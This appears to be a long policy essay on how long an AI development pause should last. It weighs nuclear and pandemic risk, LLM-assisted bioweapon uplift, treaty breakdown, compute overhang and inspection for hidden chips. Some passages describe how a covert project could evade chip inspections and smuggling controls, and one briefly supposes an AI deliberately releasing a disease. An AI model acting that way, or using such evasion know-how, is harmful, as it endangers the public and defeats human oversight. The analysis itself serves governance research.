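Natural selection does not favour a disease that kills all its hosts, but a person might try to make one. This is the main reason several estimates of existential risk are so much higher for engineered pandemics than for natural ones. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* points out that Ord's estimate is about 300 times as high. It also reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction. For engineered pandemics the figures were 10% and 2%. These medians imply that a pandemic that killed more than a billion people would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction if it were natural and a 1 in 5 chance if it were engineered.

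The superforecasters in the tournament saw much less difference between engineered and natural diseases. They put the chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%, slightly below the 1% they gave natural diseases, according to a table by Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. They thought engineered diseases were more likely than natural ones to cause extinction, but they put that chance at only 0.01%. Ord's estimate was 330 times as high.

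The case for low estimates rests partly on a lack of motive. Williams writes that many participants doubted that biological weapons have much strategic value, because an attacker cannot aim them and has other ways to kill people. They found only a few cases of a state killing more than a thousand people with such a weapon, chiefly Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War, and no case of a terrorist group doing so. As reasons for higher estimates, forecasters noted that technology will probably put such weapons within reach of more people, that a state without nuclear arms might want one as a deterrent, and that a very small number of people may want to kill everybody. Several thought attackers would find it easier to create a dangerous disease than defenders would to stop it.

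AI has added to concern about pandemics. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five expert teams on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to need until after 2030 to reach that level, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

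The experts would not necessarily now say 1.5%. Somebody who learns that a model has passed the test years early might decide that the world is more dangerous, or that the test measured something less important than it seemed to. The experts were also fairly hopeful about precautions. In a scenario where AI had made the necessary laboratory skills much more common, they put the risk at 1.25% a year. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

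Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar numbers with a different method. He studied only attacks by individuals or very small groups, using a simple model that combined past cases, interviews, forecasts and comparisons with other kinds of event. He estimated a 0.15% chance per year that such an attack would start an epidemic without AI help. If AI could help with both the science and the planning, and nobody took further precautions, his estimate rose to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, a mix of experts and superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% for these two cases.

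These are among the best-documented estimates of deliberate epidemics, but they are easy to misuse in an argument about pauses. The 1% yearly chance of an epidemic shouldn't be compared directly with the background risk in the worked case, which is a tenth as large, because the average epidemic would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Righetti's expected toll with AI help is 14,000 deaths a year, or about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That is less than one person in 5,000, and fewer than COVID-19 killed. To estimate the existential risk, one would need to know how many such epidemics would be thousands of times deadlier than average, and neither study estimates that.

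The most recent evidence suggests that the danger has grown, at least in the United States, but does not quantify it. Experts at an April 2026 biosecurity workshop said that the American government had wound down several institutions that prepare for biological threats and had withdrawn from the World Health Organization. Many of them consider the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before, according to CGSR (2026), the research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that held the workshop.

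### Mirror life

One biological danger became widely known only after Ord and the tournament's participants had made their estimates. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies. Several of them had worked towards creating mirror cells.

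They believed nobody could make a living mirror organism for at least ten years, and they asked researchers not to try unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Scientists discussed the warning at several international meetings in 2025. Many supported stopping research before it produces such an organism, but they have found it harder to agree on which preliminary research to restrict, because mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce might make useful medicines.

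The warning included no probability, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate, but it still matters for λ. If the scientists are right about the ten years, mirror life adds almost no risk during a short pause and an unknown amount during a long one. It could also be unusually hard to recover from, because it might destroy crops and wild plants as well as people. Ord and the tournament's participants could have allowed for it only as part of a general category of unforeseen dangers.

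### Why careful people differ so much

The table compares Ord's estimates with the tournament's. Ord's cover a century and include permanent collapse, while the tournament's cover 2022 to 2100 and count only extinction or a fall in the world population to fewer than 5,000. The last row adds the two yearly rates.

| Cause | Ord | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
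| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.012% |
| Both together, per year | 0.035% | 0.020% | 0.001% |

Ord and the superforecasters disagree about which danger is greater. Ord considers pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war about six times as dangerous as pandemics. The experts' estimate of the danger from pandemics is more than eighty times the superforecasters'.

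Some of that gap probably comes from how the institute found its experts. Williams says the institute recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, whose members are likely to worry more than the average biologist. Eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students. Only seven of the 14 answered the final survey, so the median could change a great deal if one or two of them dropped out.

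The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. When the institute asked about particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists, experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates, but the experts thought the overall danger was far greater. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect the overall risk with its causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind, such as an AI releasing a disease on purpose. If the experts did have AI in mind, part of their overall estimate is risk from AI and should not count as background risk.

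Superforecasters tend to start with how often something has happened and adjust from there. This has worked well for questions about the next few months. For an event that has never happened, it almost automatically produces very low probabilities, which will be wrong if technology is about to change the odds. Experts more often start with how a disaster could unfold. This can help them see new dangers earlier, but a vivid story can also seem more likely than it is.

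The tournament's scores cannot establish whose estimates of the risk are more accurate. Nobody could wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and in both groups the high scorers saw less danger. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and that they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss their forecasts with each other.

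The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Participants who did well on these questions were as worried about the long term as those who did badly. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters slightly less on engineered diseases, where AI progress matters, but it has little bearing on nuclear war.

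### A percentage point or three per decade

In an online discussion of how long a pause should last, one participant opposed a 200-year pause because each decade would add "another percentage point or three" of existential risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. That is 0.1% to 0.3% a year, or 18% to 46% over 200 years, which would be a strong argument against waiting so long.

The forum estimate is much higher than the published ones. Ord's figures for nuclear war and pandemics come to about a third of a percentage point per decade. He also allows for other dangers, including some nobody has foreseen, and puts total existential risk for the century at one in six, with AI alone at one in ten. If the dangers are independent, removing AI leaves about 7.4% for the century, or 0.077% a year. That is about three-quarters of a percentage point per decade, still a little below the bottom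 of the forum range.

The forum estimate matches what the tournament implies about catastrophes not caused by AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median chance of any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 as 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. Removing the tournament's separate figures for AI, 12% and 2.13%, leaves roughly 0.12% and 0.09% a year, or about one percentage point per decade in both groups. This calculation is rough, because medians do not subtract neatly and the 12% comes from the AI experts alone.

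So one percentage point per decade is a reasonable estimate of the chance that something other than AI kills a tenth of humanity. Existential risk would be that high only if humanity almost never recovered from such disasters, and it would reach three points only if the disasters were also three times as common. Few of the forecasters believed anything like that. Someone could defend the higher figure by expecting very dangerous new technologies, or by arguing that a disaster humanity survived might still end the pause and leave desperate governments to build superintelligence carelessly. Those possibilities are serious, but they would have to be argued for separately.

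The evidence supports a background risk between 0.001% and 0.1% a year. The lower end is the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from nuclear war and pandemics. It is probably too low, because it leaves out unrecoverable collapse, mirror life and anything unforeseen. The upper end is slightly above Ord's figure for everything except AI. Values between 0.01% and 0.1% seem easier to defend than either extreme. The worked case uses 0.1%, the cautious end of that range. Using 0.01% instead would lengthen the best wait in that case from 39 years to about 62.

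Historical counts show only how often pandemics on the scale of 1918 occur and that the chance of nuclear war is not very high. Nobody has observed how often a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leads to extinction or permanent collapse. That fraction could be 1% or nearly 100%, and any estimate of it relies on judgement.

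## How a pause and other dangers affect each other

The stopping rule treats background risk as fixed, but a pause would change how likely wars and pandemics are, and a war or pandemic could end the pause.

### Whether a world that can pause is already safer

People who favour a very long pause have a good objection to the estimates of background risk given so far, which apply to a world where the great powers cooperate on very little. Governments that had kept a ban on superintelligence for a century could probably also prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The remaining risks would be natural disasters, which are rare, along with political decay and unforeseen dangers.

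Part of this objection is that a pause's survival is evidence about the level of background risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be cooperative or quarrelsome. In a cooperative world, the pause has a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year and background risk is 0.02%. In a quarrelsome world, the figures are 5% and 0.18%. Background risk then averages 0.1%, as in the worked case. If the pause is still in force after fifty years, there is about a 90% chance that the world is cooperative, and the expected background risk drops to about 0.035%. This estimate drops even though the pause itself has made nothing safer in this example.

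A government deciding today does not have that evidence yet, so it has to plan for the average. Even if it could assume 0.035% from the start, the best wait in the worked case would grow only from 39 years to about 50.

The objection is stronger if cooperation on AI leads to cooperation on other things, but there is only limited historical evidence that cooperation spreads in this way. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* describes arms control as a "cooperative bright spot" in rivalries that otherwise continue. Its example is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Both countries announced that they had met its limits by the deadline in February 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. In the 1970s the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox while secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that broke a treaty it had signed.

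The nuclear powers are barely cooperating even on nuclear weapons. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations on limits are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Supporters of a long pause could fairly answer that these governments have not agreed to a pause either, and that if they ever did, their relations would probably have improved first.

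The other dangers might also get worse again. A pause signed in 1926 would have had to outlast the Second World War and the Soviet Union to be in force today. Background risk would probably be lower in a world where a pause had lasted, but it would be a mistake to count on it falling as low as the risk from asteroids and volcanoes.

### Dangers a pause could create or prolong

People would keep using existing models during a pause, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Users would also keep finding new uses for these models, presumably including new crimes. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

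Kokotajlo thinks governments can manage most misuse by individuals and small groups, but he makes an exception for bioweapons because attacking may be easier than defending. A pause would prolong a vulnerable period if the next generation of models would help defenders more than attackers, and would keep the danger from growing if the reverse is true, but nobody knows which side those models would help more.

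A pause's effect on the risk of war is also uncertain. A state that suspected a rival of running a covert project might bomb the project's facilities, and the rival might retaliate. But racing to build superintelligence could also cause a war, since a country about to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to strike first. Kokotajlo lists a third world war among the five main problems with the race. A pause removes the reason to strike first only while each side believes the other is complying, so its effect on the risk of war depends heavily on how good the inspections are.

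Enforcement could also become oppressive. Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that ordinary phones and laptops don't contain these chips, and that combining hundreds of weaker chips works badly. The largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models.

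A pause may not be enforceable for a century. As chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous model might eventually take only the equipment of a university laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* accepts that preventing this entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown in economic growth, and gives this as a reason to end the pause within a few decades.

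*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, describes a danger that would arise much sooner. The plan would let people use AI widely but put nearly all of that use in data centres that governments can monitor. If businesses and politicians did most of their thinking with AI, governments could read most of what they thought. The plan would guarantee unrecorded use on only a tiny share of the world's AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with far more private use, and that every alternative except a full shutdown would make surveillance worse. A full shutdown would leave less AI use to spy on, but if it lasted long enough, the controls would have to extend to a growing number of ordinary computers.

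### What superintelligence would add to other defences

Superintelligence could reduce background risk, as Bostrom expects, but people can also reduce it in other ways. Only the additional reduction from superintelligence, beyond what people could achieve without it, is a reason to end a pause sooner.

Some of the other ways to reduce these dangers have worked well. Arms control treaties helped cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Companies developed and tested the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs before anyone has identified the disease. All of these have limits. The remaining warheads may be enough to cause a nuclear winter, and filters do nothing for crops threatened by mirror bacteria. But governments could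 do much more with the tools they already have, and the obstacle is usually money or politics.

If such measures halved background risk in the worked case, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the best wait would grow from 39 years to 46, and the overall chance of success would rise from about 95% to 97%. Moving the launch date ten years closer to the best one would raise the chance of success by less.

AI might protect people from a reckless leader, which vaccines and treaties cannot do. In Plan A, people give aligned AIs control of nuclear weapons in about 2040, while elected and party leaders continue to make ordinary policy. If somebody staged a coup and ordered a launch for no reason, the AIs would refuse. People would need extraordinary confidence that the AIs were aligned, because if they were mistaken, they would be giving nuclear weapons to machines with the wrong goals.

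The AIs that take control in this scenario are roughly as capable as the best human experts, but not yet superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten observes that after the handover there would be much less reason to hurry, and people could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it. So AI well short of superintelligence might reduce background risk enough to justify a longer wait for superintelligence. A pause that held AI below expert level would prevent that.

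### Disasters that humanity survives but the pause does not

Wars and pandemics that are too small to add to λ could still end a pause.

COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, but it helped to undo New START. The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections of each other's nuclear bases during the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the limits on weapons, and the United States detected no breach. But NTI reports that without inspections, American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. An AI pause would probably be even more fragile without inspections, because satellite images can reveal missile silos but not what a chip is computing.

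A pandemic with the impact of COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring each year, according to the estimate quoted earlier. Even if only one in ten such pandemics ended the pause, the chance of a pandemic ending it would be 0.2% a year, twice the background risk in the worked case.

A larger disaster could leave frightened governments racing each other to build superintelligence, with no inspectors and little money for safety. Each might see it as the quickest way to recover, or as its only protection against a neighbour that built it first. Each would then accept a greater risk in launching it, like the threatened government in Binder's model.

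A disaster could make superintelligence harder to build. Only a few factories can produce advanced AI chips, and the most important are in Taiwan. A war there might stop more AI development than any treaty. A pandemic would leave the factories and data centres standing, so it might be worse for a pause than a war that killed as many people.

### How long agreements last

If a pause has a 3% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 40% chance of lasting 30 years and a 5% chance of lasting 100. At 1% a year, the chances are 74% and 37%. Nobody can know the rate for a treaty that does not exist, but the record of other agreements gives some idea.

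Astral Codex Ten considers a collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly and cites arms control as the clearest precedent. START I, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994 and expired in 2009. New START replaced it in 2011, and Russia suspended it in 2023. One breakdown in about 27 years of working limits and inspections suggests a rate of nearly 4% a year. The Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran restricted its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, broke down sooner. It took effect in January 2016, and the United States left in May 2018.

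New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. The expiry ended nearly half a century of treaties between the two countries, according to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what’s next?*. Until then they had repeatedly replaced old treaties with new ones, so cooperation lasted much longer than any single agreement. It also survived some serious disputes. The Soviet Union had said that it would have grounds to leave START if the United States abandoned the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States abandoned that treaty in 2002, but Russia stayed in START and negotiated a further treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

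Several other agreements have lasted. The Antarctic Treaty has kept military bases off the continent since 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970. The Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has been in force since 1989. Adding these three to START, New START and the Iran deal gives two breakdowns in about 187 treaty-years, a rate of roughly 1% a year. That rate depends heavily on which treaties one counts.

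A pause would probably be harder to keep than the three treaties that lasted. Countries gave up little of immediate value in Antarctica, and manufacturers found affordable substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived even though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left to build a bomb, but a pause might not survive one such country with enough chips. START is therefore the closest comparison, and 3% is a reasonable guess for the yearly chance that a pause would collapse. A shared fear of extinction might, however, hold an AI agreement together better than the fear of nuclear war held START.

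### What a breakdown would cost

How much the risk of a breakdown should shorten a pause depends on what happens afterwards. Let b be the yearly chance that the pause breaks down, and suppose that a race to superintelligence follows immediately and ends in existential catastrophe with probability q. Waiting then improves the odds as long as

−r′ > λ(1 − r) + b(q − r)

The last term is new. It multiplies the chance of a breakdown by the extra danger of a race compared with a sanctioned launch today. If the race would be no more dangerous than that launch, q equals r and the term disappears. If q stays constant and transition risk falls at rate k as before, the risk worth accepting at launch becomes

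r* = (λ + bq)/(k + λ + b)

The table applies this to the worked case. In the fourth column, a breakdown always returns transition risk to its starting level of 50%, as if nobody had learned anything during the pause. In the last column, the racers use what safety researchers have learned, but their haste doubles the risk from the level it had fallen to.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Best wait if the risk returns to 50% | Best wait if the risk doubles |
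|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 39 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 22 years | 38 years |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 17 years | 37 years |
| 3% | 40% | 5% | 14 years | 36 years |

If a breakdown wipes out the benefit of waiting, a 3% chance of one each year shortens the best wait from 39 years to 14. A planner who ignored that risk and aimed for 39 years would have about a 64% chance of success instead of 74%. But if most of the safety research survives a breakdown and people use it, the risk hardly changes the best wait.

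Astral Codex Ten warns that if people did nothing for fifty years, the agreement would probably collapse and the world would be "right back where we started". That corresponds to the 50% column and fairly describes a pause that also stopped safety research. If researchers spent those fifty years learning how to align AI, the world would be better prepared when the race resumed, provided the racing governments listened to them.

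### Overhang

A pause could also leave the world in a worse position when AI development resumes, because computing power or methods can pile up in the meantime and make later progress abruptly faster. This buildup, called overhang, can happen if companies keep making chips that they aren't allowed to use for training more capable models, or if researchers keep discovering algorithms that nobody is allowed to use.

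Plan A slows improvements in software from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of AI chips grow, so that people can use AI widely and run safer but less efficient models. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how this would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, if the deal broke down. The stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

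Nobody could check the safety of each new model at that speed. The speed also makes the pause less stable, because a government that thinks its rival could reach superintelligence within a week has a strong reason to go first. More companies and countries would have enough chips to try, and they could start using a stock of forbidden algorithms almost at once. Treaties usually give other members some warning of withdrawal. New START required three months' notice, but in Davidson's scenario superintelligence could arrive long before the notice ran out.

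How much this matters depends on how dangerous superintelligence would have been without the deal. Davidson points out that if superintelligence was 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk was 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the overhang could make things much worse. In the table's terms, if overhang raised the risk after a breakdown from 50% to 80%, the best wait at a 3% yearly chance of breakdown would fall from 14 years to about 10.

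A pause that also stopped the growth of computing power would leave much less overhang. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted comes closer to this, since it restricts research as well as training. Kokotajlo objects to a full shutdown mainly because he thinks it probably would not last and AI progress would then resume at full speed. He says he might change his mind if a shutdown turned out to be easier to agree on and more stable.

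### Making progress reversible

The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with overhang by destroying the new chips if the deal fails. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Any race would then start with roughly the computing power that existed before the deal.

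Kokotajlo describes two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's data centres, and recommends using both. Engineers could design each country's chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's centres, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops arrived. Seizing these centres would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

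Destroying the chips would be enormously expensive for both sides. Kokotajlo wants it to be, because governments might threaten to do it over tariffs if it were cheap. He wants them to do it only to stop something they fear even more.

Davidson doubts that the arrangement would work in time. If inspectors took days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A cheating government could secretly disable the shutdown codes, fly in troops to defend its data centres, or copy its best models elsewhere before losing the chips. It also gets harder with more than two powers. If only China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

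He is more worried that governments would choose not to do it. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear power from attacking. Here, that fear would discourage the country that has to punish a cheat, because it could lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have an extra reason to hold back. Under the deal, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but if both lost their new chips, it would have only a tenth as much, because the United States had far more before the deal.

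The damage from enforcing a pause would also keep growing. To prevent a quick recovery, governments would have to destroy the chip factories and much of the robot industry, which could eventually be most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might decide instead, and bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

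Governments would also have to decide what counts as a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether a new training method was about to cause an intelligence explosion, and they often disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan leaves governments to settle such disputes through bargaining and threats. It adds that a country might destroy the chips for other reasons, for instance because its own economy depended on them less than its rival's. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than none, and invited people to suggest a better one.

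Kokotajlo concedes that governments might be "too chicken" to act if a launch looked probably but not certainly safe. He thinks the world would still be better off than it is now, since it would have had several extra years to prepare, and governments would act if they were really frightened. That is plausible when the danger is obvious, but less reassuring in the case he fears most, where regulators mistake a dangerous system for a safe one.

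Davidson would avoid most of the problem by starting with the opposite policy, halting construction of new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, competitors would need years to build more computing power. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but sees two drawbacks: nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and safer kinds of AI may need much more computing power than the most efficient ones. Covert projects can also get software through leaks far more easily than they can get data centres.

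Davidson's best argument is that a freeze on hardware would be easier to reverse than a buildup. Governments that started with a freeze could lift it later if they found that safety required more chips. If they built the chips first and then found that they could not reliably destroy them, they would have to persuade everyone to give up some of the most valuable property in the world.

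## How much computing power could be hidden

A covert project might get its algorithms through leaks, but it would still need thousands of specialised chips to run them, and chips are much harder to obtain in secret. The danger therefore depends partly on how many chips inspectors would miss. Estimates range from about 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) to more than a million.

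### Why training takes so many chips, and so few companies make them

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though in practice companies get perhaps 40% of that. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a single H100 would have needed more than 300 years to train it. Ten thousand could do it in about 12 days. They would need very fast cables between them, because each chip does part of the calculation and constantly exchanges results with the others.

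The leading companies use far more chips than that. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and experts expect a single model could take millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ordinary devices are a poor substitute. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and Astral Codex Ten points out that not even the Chinese government could secretly use that many.

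Very few companies can make AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty came up earlier, lists the bottlenecks. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips require. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use.

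Inspectors could watch these plants with cameras and count components at each stage of production. Research is much harder to watch, because it needs no factory and often only a few chips. China is the main complication, since it is trying to build every step of the supply chain itself. Its progress has been slow, and American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a small fraction of what American companies sell.

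### How inspectors would look for hidden chips

Inspectors would probably start with chip makers' sales records. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their data centres are easy to locate. Inspectors would find many of the remaining chips through the sales records, but these list only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips.

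Inspectors could compare the number of new chips that leave each factory with the number that arrive at declared data centres. This is simpler than tracing old chips because inspectors can start counting at the factory.

Electricity use can reveal chips missing from the records. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 70 megawatts, as much as more than 50,000 American homes, and satellites could photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 5,000 would use about as much as an ordinary factory, so power data would be much weaker evidence.

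Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. MIRI's draft treaty allows inspections within 24 hours when there is a credible concern, and offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies would also look for hidden chips without the other country's permission, though they may not be very good at it yet. In a 2026 report, IFP, another Washington think tank, recommended that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing on their own, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found that estimates of China's total vary widely.

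That uncertainty about totals makes it hard to know when the search is finished. Inspectors could estimate the hidden stock by subtracting the chips they have found from the number ever made, but if that number could be wrong by 5%, they couldn't tell whether 1% was missing. Exact factory records would help, but some old chips have broken or been scrapped without anyone recording it.

### From a percentage to a number of chips

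The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. It reasons that most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that inspectors could trace the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of Plan A that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could require their owners to declare.

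Converting the missing 1.5% into a number of chips requires an estimate of the world's stock. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that just over 60 of the largest sites had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, so the July figure may be too high. A second method gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew equally fast, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

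At 44 million, 1.5% is 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is between a quarter and two-thirds of what Google DeepMind had a year earlier.

The 1.5% is close to a worst case for a deal that the United States enforces competently. For a skilled Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal, the AI Futures Project gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or about 44,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents today. The range covers what China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, though the United States might still have strong suspicions.

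A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team personally guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden, but says that nobody knows. The guess allows for chips hidden before the agreement began and collections of chips not designed for AI. It assumes that inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. It accompanied a draft treaty from November 2025, when the world had less than half as many chips as it does now. If the hidden share stayed the same, the range would now be about 22,000 to 1.1 million, which overlaps with most of the AI Futures Project's range.

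Neither estimate is based on a trial in which inspectors searched for chips, but 1.5% seems plausible. The five largest owners have 71% of the stock, so if all their chips are accounted for, a government would have to hide about one in twenty of the remaining chips to hide 1.5% of the total. That seems achievable with a year to prepare. A government could also order its largest companies to hide chips, but they would have to explain why their data centres held fewer chips than they had bought.

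If the pause starts later, more computing power could be hidden. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the hidden share stays constant, the hidden stock also grows 2.5-fold with each year of delay. In *AI 2040*'s scenario, the deal comes in 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents. A hidden share of 1.5% would be 3 million, but the covert project in the scenario has only about 500,000. The hidden share could fall, though, because the largest companies own more of the total each year.

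### What chip smuggling suggests

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

The median is about 3.3% of the 20 million chips sold by then, with a range of 1.5% to 8%. It is the same number of chips as the 1.5% calculated above, but that was a share of a much larger total. So smugglers probably diverted a larger share of the world's chips than the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss.

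Export controls, however, are much weaker than the inspections in a pause. American officials cannot search data centres in China, and the Chinese government has sided with the smugglers. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (November 2026) reported that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its own chief to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. A pause would oblige China to open its data centres, and inspectors might then find most of the smuggled chips in ordinary commercial use. But the report also suggests that if China decided to cheat, the ministry would run the covert project, and it would already know the smuggling routes and the middlemen.

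Outsiders have found evidence of large-scale chip smuggling even without inspections. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents in indictments and news reports, almost half its median estimate of the total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled through Malaysia, or about 75,000 H100s at $40,000 each. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched procurement, trade and company records. It found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The C4ADS findings are small compared with the estimated total, so public records alone would miss most of a smuggling operation, but they may be enough to show inspectors where to look.

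### What inspectors could verify, and how soon

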